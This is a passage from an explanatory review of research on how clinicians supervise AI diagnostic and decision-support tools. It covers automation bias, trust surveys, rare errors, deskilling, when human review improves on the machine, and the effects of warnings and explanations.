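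Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the verdict at the start. With 24 people in each group, that gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But it does not support the idea that anchoring was the main problem. The unaided answers of those who went first did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so they had often reached the right answer and then given it up, as some of the dermatology physicians who consulted CORA did.

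Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who answered first may have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were the ones at fault. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though the answers were as good as before.

That would have been a sensible conclusion at the start. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, she should put the odds at about six to one that the AI is right. But the frequency of their disagreements should have changed her mind. She would expect to disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate in about 25% of cases, and with one that is always wrong in about 80%. She would see that the AI had failed only if she kept count, because each disagreement, taken alone,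 suggests that the AI is right.

The experiment's blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, and the researchers cannot tell which had more effect. A real malfunction would probably be subtler and harder to notice than this one, but a clinician on a ward would also have the patient's history and other tests to compare with the AI's output.

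### Trust built by a good record

A clinician whose tool has been right for months will reasonably check it less. If a software update or a new kind of patient then makes the tool less accurate, she may be slow to notice. If this explanation is right, people should miss more errors after a long run of correct outputs, and those who trust a machine most should catch the fewest of its errors.

Experiments have hardly tested how a long run of correct suggestions affects clinicians, because a session with a few dozen cases cannot reproduce months of reliable performance. The mammogram readers who were badly misled by wrong suggestions had first seen ten correct ones, which, Sánchez notes, served to establish the tool's credibility. But every reader saw those ten, so the size of their effect is unknown.

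*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) offers a small piece of evidence against the idea that a run of correct recommendations makes people more likely to accept a wrong one. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each received 21 invented cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. The first four recommendations were always right and the fifth was wrong. Twenty-eight of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth, compared with a 50% acceptance rate for all the wrong recommendations. However, four cases is a very short run, and the fifth recommendation may have been easier to reject than later ones.

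People can also trust a machine that has no track record. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since both groups of patients responded in the same way. The drug worked in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, but had no effect in the second, with 118.

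| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47.2 |
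| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels and, after 60 patients, still believed that the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" group. Their own prescribing may have helped to mislead them. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that the average physician saw about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the other 30. The label appeared to be right only because the physician had given more of the first group a drug that worked. Among treated patients, the two groups recovered at the same rate, and a physician had to make that comparison to find the mistake. In the second experiment, physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients to discover that the drug was useless, but the average physician left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

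The correlations fit this account. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them. If the patients in the first experiment had been real, treating every "lowly sensitive" patient would have produced six or seven more recoveries in each group of 30. A hospital that relied on doctors to discover from experience that its software misclassifies patients could run into the same problem, because doctors who act on a classification change the outcomes they are supposed to learn from.

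Part of the error may come from how physicians understood the question. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some physicians may have reported that recovery rate instead of the difference the drug made. That would help explain why they rated a useless drug so highly, but not why they rated it lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often.

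In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, somewhat above neutral. The researchers had expected physicians who rated the AI as more reliable to follow its labels more closely, but the ratings did not predict how physicians prescribed.

Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the experiments had no group that received the same information from a human colleague, so they do not show that the physicians deferred to the labels because a machine had produced them. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a similar task with members of the public, without explicitly presenting the classification as the work of an AI. People may be slow to question any classification that seems authoritative. The researchers also did not tell the physicians whether the AI had been validated,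 and the physicians may have assumed it had, as they would with a product installed in their hospital.

### Why surveys of trust are weak evidence of checking

Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study, mostly of nurses, suggests that a hospital could not find out whether its staff were checking a machine by asking how much they trusted it, as it could if trust caused people to stop checking. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the machine's recommendation, then rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower on the average of the three ratings, but participants still accepted 374 of the 748.

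They rejected about one in six of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, and a lower rating changes it only if the rating falls below some threshold. A nurse who accepts anything she rates at 4 or above might rate good advice 5.2 and bad advice 4.4. She would then accept both, even though her ratings look well calibrated.

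Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points for their decision, so they had more feedback than most clinicians get. But the nurses had to judge diagnoses and treatments that they would not ordinarily decide alone, and they may have accepted advice that they felt unqualified to reject. The researchers counted 50 unanswered items as rejections. Without those, the acceptance rate for wrong advice rises slightly to 51.7%, and the rejection rate for correct advice falls from 16.5% to 13.2%.

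Trust ratings in the heart-sound experiment were also a poor guide to the AI's accuracy. As the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, the average rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. A manager who saw only those ratings would have little reason to suspect that the AI had become unreliable.

A rating of trust does not measure whether a clinician checked the evidence. One clinician can trust a tool because she checks it every day and finds it accurate. Another may distrust it but accept its advice because she is busy or because overriding it would expose her to legal risk. The logs of which drug references students opened are much better evidence of checking than either clinician's questionnaire answers would be.

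### Rare errors

Even someone who expects a machine to fail may miss the failure if she has to wait long enough for it. On this explanation, warning supervisors that the machine can be wrong should do little good, because their beliefs about it are not the problem. Detection should get worse as errors become rarer and as the supervisor watches for longer.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge built an argument on this weakness. She was a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, where operators supervise automated plants. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The result, according to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), is an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody managed to eliminate. The main ones are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

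People are poorly suited to monitoring for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 indicating that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, applies the point to drivers who are supposed to take the wheel of a self-driving car in an emergency. The same limit applies to a medic watching a closed-loop infusion controller that needs correcting once a month. The designer has removed the active work that would have kept the medic's attention on the patient and left only the monitoring.

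Rarity also affects decision support, particularly when the software gives no alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as positive reassurance, regardless of what they know about how often the system misses things. Their example is software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If one film in 100 showed a nodule and the software wrongly marked a tenth of the healthy films, it would leave about 8,900 of 10,000 films unmarked, and five of those would contain a nodule. A radiologist would have to read nearly 1,800 unmarked films to find each missed nodule. An unmarked film is therefore very likely to be free of nodules, which makes it hard to keep looking for them.

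Karraz and Shahin offer this as a hypothesis, without new data, but it fits the finding that mammography readers missed many more cancers when commercial software left them unmarked. Karraz and Shahin also argue that cognitive forcing cannot help, because when the software flags nothing, the clinician has no prompt to respond to. That is true only if clinicians have to record an independent view just for the cases the software flags. Requiring them to record their findings on every film before seeing any output would also cover the unflagged cases, as the procedure in the heart-sound experiment did, but it would take much more time.

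There is little direct evidence on rare errors in medicine. In the experiments on wrong advice, the machine made errors far too often to test people's vigilance. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice that the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, which shows that people can miss frequent errors too. Rarity probably matters most for monitors, pumps and screening software.

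### Loss of skill

Bainbridge also worried that automation leaves operators poorly prepared to take over. They need skill, which comes from practice, and an up-to-date picture of the situation, which comes from being involved, and automation deprives them of both. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to monitoring, since a supervisor without the skill to do the task would not know what to look for. Loss of skill would thus make every other problem in supervision worse, and it would build up over years while the machine appeared to be working well.

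As an example of deskilling, AHRQ describes a radiologist who gradually loses confidence or proficiency in reading images without AI. It also mentions the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. By that reasoning, a doctor who reads and approves the machine's conclusions all day would learn less from her cases than one who reached her own.

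The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. For colonoscopies performed without AI, it compares the adenoma detection rate in the three months before the AI was introduced with the rate in the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

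The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI caused it, then in about one patient in 17, endoscopists who had become used to the AI missed adenomas they would previously have found.

But the study was observational, and other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Counting the examinations with AI, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first, so the endoscopists may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age, sex and other factors did not capture. The study did not include similar centres without AI for comparison, so a decline that was happening anyway would look the same as an effect of the AI.

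Even if the AI was responsible, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They were very experienced, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations. They might instead have got used to a machine that draws a box around each polyp, and so looked less hard when it was switched off. Researchers could test this by removing the AI for a few weeks and continuing to measure detection. If detection recovered within days, the problem was probably habit or effort, whereas a slow recovery would suggest lost skill. Randomly choosing which centres got the AI first would deal with most of the other explanations.

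Participants in the heart-sound experiment had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, but this did not help them catch the AI's errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it might still help preserve diagnostic skill in hospitals, because clinicians would go on making diagnoses themselves, though each patient would take more time.

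## Does a supervised machine do better than the machine or the clinician alone?

A clinician who reviews a machine's output usually does better than she would alone, but in many experiments the machine alone did at least as well. Her review can correct the machine's errors, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If the machine is accurate, the second effect can easily be larger, because she reviews many more right answers than wrong ones.

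### The arithmetic of review

For cases that have one right answer, the accuracy of a machine and its reviewer together is

J = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Here p is the machine's accuracy, a is the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects.

In an invented example, a machine is right in 90% of cases (p = 0.90). The clinician who reviews its output accepts 95% of its right answers (a = 0.95) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (c = 0.40). Their joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895. If the clinician would score 0.80 alone, this is 9.5 percentage points better than her unaided work, but slightly worse than the 0.90 the machine would score without her review.

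Subtracting p from J gives the effect of review on the machine's score, which is (1 − p)·c − p·(1 − a). Review therefore improves on the machine only if

(1 − p)·c > p·(1 − a)

A supervised machine does better than the machine alone only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils. In 1,000 cases, the clinician in the example corrects 40 of the machine's 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 right answers.

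This condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine were right 99% of the time and the clinician behaved as before, she would correct 4 errors in 1,000 cases but reject about 50 right answers, and joint accuracy would be 0.945. To break even, she could reject at most about one right answer in 22 with the 90% machine, but only about one in 250 with the 99% machine. Even a reviewer who corrected every error would do worse than the 99% machine alone if she rejected more than about 1% of its right answers. In practice, a clinician who knew that the machine was nearly always right would probably challenge it less often, so she would reject fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones.

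The same example shows how automation bias can coexist with a net benefit. Suppose the clinician's errors are unrelated to the machine's. In the 100 cases that the machine gets wrong, she would be right 80 times working alone but is right only 40 times as its reviewer, because she gives the machine too much weight. This leaves 40 patients worse off. In the other 900 cases, she would be right 720 times alone and is right 855 times with the machine, which leaves 135 patients better off. The net gain is 95 patients in 1,000.

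CORA's advice also raised the accuracy of the dermatology physicians who consulted it, although it sometimes misled them. Counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that, after seeing the advice, physicians were right in about 90% of the cases where CORA was right and about a third of the cases where it was wrong. At those rates, their review would improve on the machine's accuracy only if the machine were right less than about 76% of the time, and CORA was right considerably more often than that.

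### Physicians and language models on written cases

Language models now outscore physicians in many tests of diagnosis, which makes it harder for physicians to improve the models' diagnoses by reviewing them. In a 2026 study described by Gupta in the Hindustan Times, an autonomous system called MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues first drew wide attention to the problem. Physicians who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored only slightly higher on written cases than those with conventional resources, with a median of 76% compared with 74%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians lacked skill in prompting the model, and about a third of the physicians had never used generative AI before.

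Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to improve how well the physician and the model performed together by changing how they worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with the model.

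The trial gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six of the cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer before seeing it and then revise. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the reasoning and the final diagnosis, much as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

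| | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Clinician with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 87% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Both ways of working improved on conventional resources, by 9.9 percentage points when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 points when the physician did (4.0 to 9.6). Neither did better than the AI alone. The difference between the teams and the AI was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so the trial cannot show that the teams were as good as the AI. The 87% in the table comes from the paper's results, while its abstract gives 90%.

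The "clinician alone" score comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. They had a second look at each case as well as the AI's help, and the trial had no group that took a second look without AI. Some of the 6.8-point gain may therefore come from reconsidering the case rather than from the AI.

The AI was also less independent than a second opinion should be. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, although it was instructed to disregard them. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnosis may reassure her without giving her new evidence, and it is less likely to be right when she is wrong.

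*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) covers treatment and follow-up as well as diagnosis. Its benchmark uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists rated dozens of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. A revised version includes a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources in two cases, could also use GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, in another two, and could use any resource they liked in the last two.

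An automated grader compared each plan with the specialists' ratings. Plans lost points for including inappropriate actions or omitting appropriate ones, and lost more points for more serious errors. Physicians scored higher when they were allowed AI, but still below leading models working alone. They made little use of the AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and their plans omitted many of its appropriate recommendations.

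Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. The physicians evidently knew useful things that the model had left out. But this gain would have come from pooling the two lists without rejecting anything, so the physicians would have contributed by adding their own ideas, not by vetoing the machine's.

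The scoring probably exaggerates how much the physicians lost. The grader was strict about omissions and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A busy doctor may not write down that she will explain the treatment and see the patient again, but a language model readily lists such steps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, although the instructions asked both physicians and models for complete plans.

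### How often the team beats both of its members

A meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the Hindustan Times, clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

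The same 52 studies could therefore support two different policies. If a hospital is choosing between clinicians with AI and clinicians without it, the seven-point gain favours buying the software. If the AI could safely and legally act alone, the more relevant finding is that most teams did not outperform their better member. A reviewer might still be worth employing, for instance to catch the most dangerous errors, but the hospital could not justify the salary on the grounds of higher average accuracy.

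Results from outside medicine fit the formula. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is because a skilled person can correct the many errors of a weak machine, whereas a weaker reviewer of a strong machine sees mostly right answers and can make them wrong by changing them.

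*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes how much these results reveal about what teams could achieve. It re-analyzes all 74 studies behind them and argues that the researchers paid too little attention to human learning. A clinician who found out each time whether she had been right to reject the machine's advice might learn when to trust it. The objection is reasonable for one-hour experiments, but feedback does not always teach the right lesson. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues learned what happened to all 60 of their fictional patients and still believed in meaningless labels.

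Reviews confined to medicine also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, in which AI sometimes improved decisions and sometimes did not. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined trials of language models. Clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone in the studies that tested both.

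### Nurses who were good at what the algorithm was bad at

A clinician and a machine are most likely to do better together than either does alone when they are good at different cases. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment at Ohio State University with such a pairing. The researchers tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past intensive care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings to those who did not.

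All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI output, a predicted probability of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and annotations. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom nurses without AI assessed easily.

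*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account of the study, reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. With misleading predictions, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, including in routine cases that they would have judged correctly alone. Annotations highlighting data made little difference, even when the data did not support the prediction.

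In the formula, c depends on what a reviewer does after seeing the machine's answer, so the nurses' unaided skill was a poor guide to it. That skill suggested that c would be high, because the nurses could judge the cases that the algorithm got wrong. A hospital that tested its nurses and its algorithm separately, and assumed that each would make up for the other's weaknesses, would expect far too much from the pair.

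Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, and experienced intensive care nurses might have resisted misleading predictions more. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle the question. The percentages for the best and worst predictions also don't measure how often each kind occurs, so a ward where misleading predictions were rare could still gain on average.

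### Patients in Kenya

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from working with AI, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients. Two large randomized trials did follow patients.

The first study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the clinics' electronic records with an AI system and 51 to use them without it. The system, based on GPT-4o, read what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

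The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a need for emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but less than 9% of those in the group without AI.

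The effect on diagnosis was clearer. Family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But officers could copy the system's text into the record, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

Better diagnoses may not measurably reduce treatment failure, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician decides, and others fail to recover for reasons unrelated to the visit. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The system may therefore have prevented some failures, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

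Officers often failed to act on good advice. The panel's physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those decisions followed less suitable advice, so at least 634 followed good advice. In these cases, underreliance was a much bigger problem than automation bias.

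Red alerts appeared when the system detected a critical problem in what the officer had written, so they are not typical of all the advice. The panel also judged on paper, without the patient present or a queue waiting. But these decisions about real patients suggest that a can be low in practice. The trial had no group in which the AI acted alone, so it cannot show whether the officers improved on the machine.

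### Women screened in Sweden

The second trial, MASAI, tested AI in the Swedish breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result for nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by either one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

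The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found between rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial met its aim of showing that interval cancers were no more than 20% more common with AI. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

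The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to women. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers caught by screening, out of all those found at screening or afterwards. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening round. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the woman. The European panel thinks the extra detections mostly reflect a real benefit, because most of the tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

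MASAI is the best evidence that clinicians can benefit from a machine despite automation bias. Swedish radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the software left them unmarked, as the readers in Chen and colleagues' experiment did, but the trial found no sign that these misses outweighed the gains. The two results are compatible because Chen's readers looked at a test set full of the software's failures, while the trial counted all the women who came for screening.

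The trial compared scan reading by AI plus one or two radiologists with reading by two radiologists without AI. It did not test the AI alone or a single unaided radiologist, so it does not measure what human review added to the AI's performance. It also varied the number of radiologists who read each scan, and some of the benefit may have come from giving the riskier scans to two readers. A clinic could do that without asking anyone to approve the AI's conclusions.

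### What average accuracy hides

A single score for the team doesn't show how much accuracy is lost when clinicians wrongly overrule the machine. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI model that was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues likewise ignored most corrections and scored about 15 points below the AI they were reviewing.

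Wrongly overruling a machine is also harder to notice than automation bias. If a clinician follows a wrong recommendation and the patient suffers, investigators can find the recommendation in the record, but if she rejects a correct one and the patient recovers slowly, nobody may ask whether following it would have helped. Hospitals therefore hear more about the first kind of error, and may encourage clinicians to reject advice more often than is good for patients.

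An average improvement can hide harm in individual cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases after seeing the AI's analysis, but did worse in 12 (8%). Nearly all the losses were a single point on a four-point scale. The score does not show whether a lost point meant a slightly less useful test or a missed emergency.

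Rare disasters hardly affect an average and may not appear in a trial. In Kenya, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, which is far too few to tell whether the system prevents or causes such events. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing teams separately on cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails outright, so that good results where it does well do not cancel out bad results where it fails.

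The formula has the same weakness, because it counts every error equally. In the example with the 90% machine, the clinician corrected 40 errors and changed 45 right answers to wrong ones. If the errors she corrected were missed heart attacks and the ones she introduced were unnecessary blood tests, her review was worth having even though it lowered accuracy. If the reverse was true, her review did far more harm than the drop of half a percentage point indicates.

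One remedy is to weight each error by its harm. Review is then worthwhile if the corrections prevent more harm than the new errors cause. With the 99% machine, the same clinician corrects 4 errors in 1,000 cases and changes about 50 right answers to wrong ones, so the average error she corrects has to be at least 12 times as harmful as the average one she introduces. Wu and colleagues count a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one and 3 times as bad as a moderate one. On that scale, her review would be worthwhile if she corrected severe errors and introduced mild ones, but not if she introduced moderate ones.

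## What helps a clinician catch the machine's errors?

A clinician's review is more valuable if she corrects more of the machine's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Researchers have tried warning clinicians about doubtful output, explaining it, hiding it, changing whether the clinician or the machine answers first, and training clinicians to be critical. Some of these remedies raise average scores, but few experiments show that they make clinicians better at telling wrong advice from right.

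### Warning lights

Clinicians who cannot check everything could at least check the outputs most likely to be wrong. The nudge trial that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026 tested a way to direct clinicians' attention to those outputs. According to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the 72 participants were physicians with at least 10 hours of structured training on language models. Each judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

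The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians knew roughly what to expect of it. The second showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light for the particular case, based on the average of three language models from different families.

Qazi and colleagues had reviewers score the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group that saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the true effect could be trivial or about as large as the 14-point loss from flawed advice in the team's earlier trial. Everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which one worked.

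The trial's abstract gives only this one difference, not separate effects for right and wrong advice. The advice was wrong in half of the six cases. Suppose 7.6 points is the average over all six. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they must have raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. If they instead made physicians less willing to follow right advice, and so lowered scores by 5 points in those cases, they must have raised scores by about 20 points when the advice was wrong. With a tool that was wrong in only 5% of cases, the first pair of effects would raise the average score by just under one point, and the second would lower it by nearly four.

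The lights may also work less well on a model's own mistakes. The three models that rated ChatGPT's advice had not made the planted errors, so they were well placed to detect them. If ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong, other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate the wrong answer highly. A high rating could then do harm. In one of two experiments that Jackson and colleagues found on displaying an AI's certainty, the display improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty.

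### Explanations

Designers add explanations to make an output easier to check. For a scan, this is often an overlay that highlights the regions that most influenced the result. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested such overlays on 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others from one the researchers had systematically biased.

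Clinicians scored 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised their score by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, and this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They might undo as much as half of the harm, but the experiment gives little reason to think they undo all of it.

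The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy did not recover even when some of the overlays revealed the AI's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use such a clue, a clinician has to realise that the highlighted region is irrelevant to the diagnosis, which may take as much thought as reading the film herself.

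Later studies of explanations have had mixed results. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Explanations sometimes reduced trust in wrong advice, but in three studies they made clinicians more likely to accept it. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and adding an explanatory overlay raised it only to 88.5%.

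Language models can produce written explanations, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a coloured overlay. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

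| GPT-4 output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was also correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the plain output, though they followed right diagnoses somewhat more often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases compared with 75%). The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's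 correctness, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

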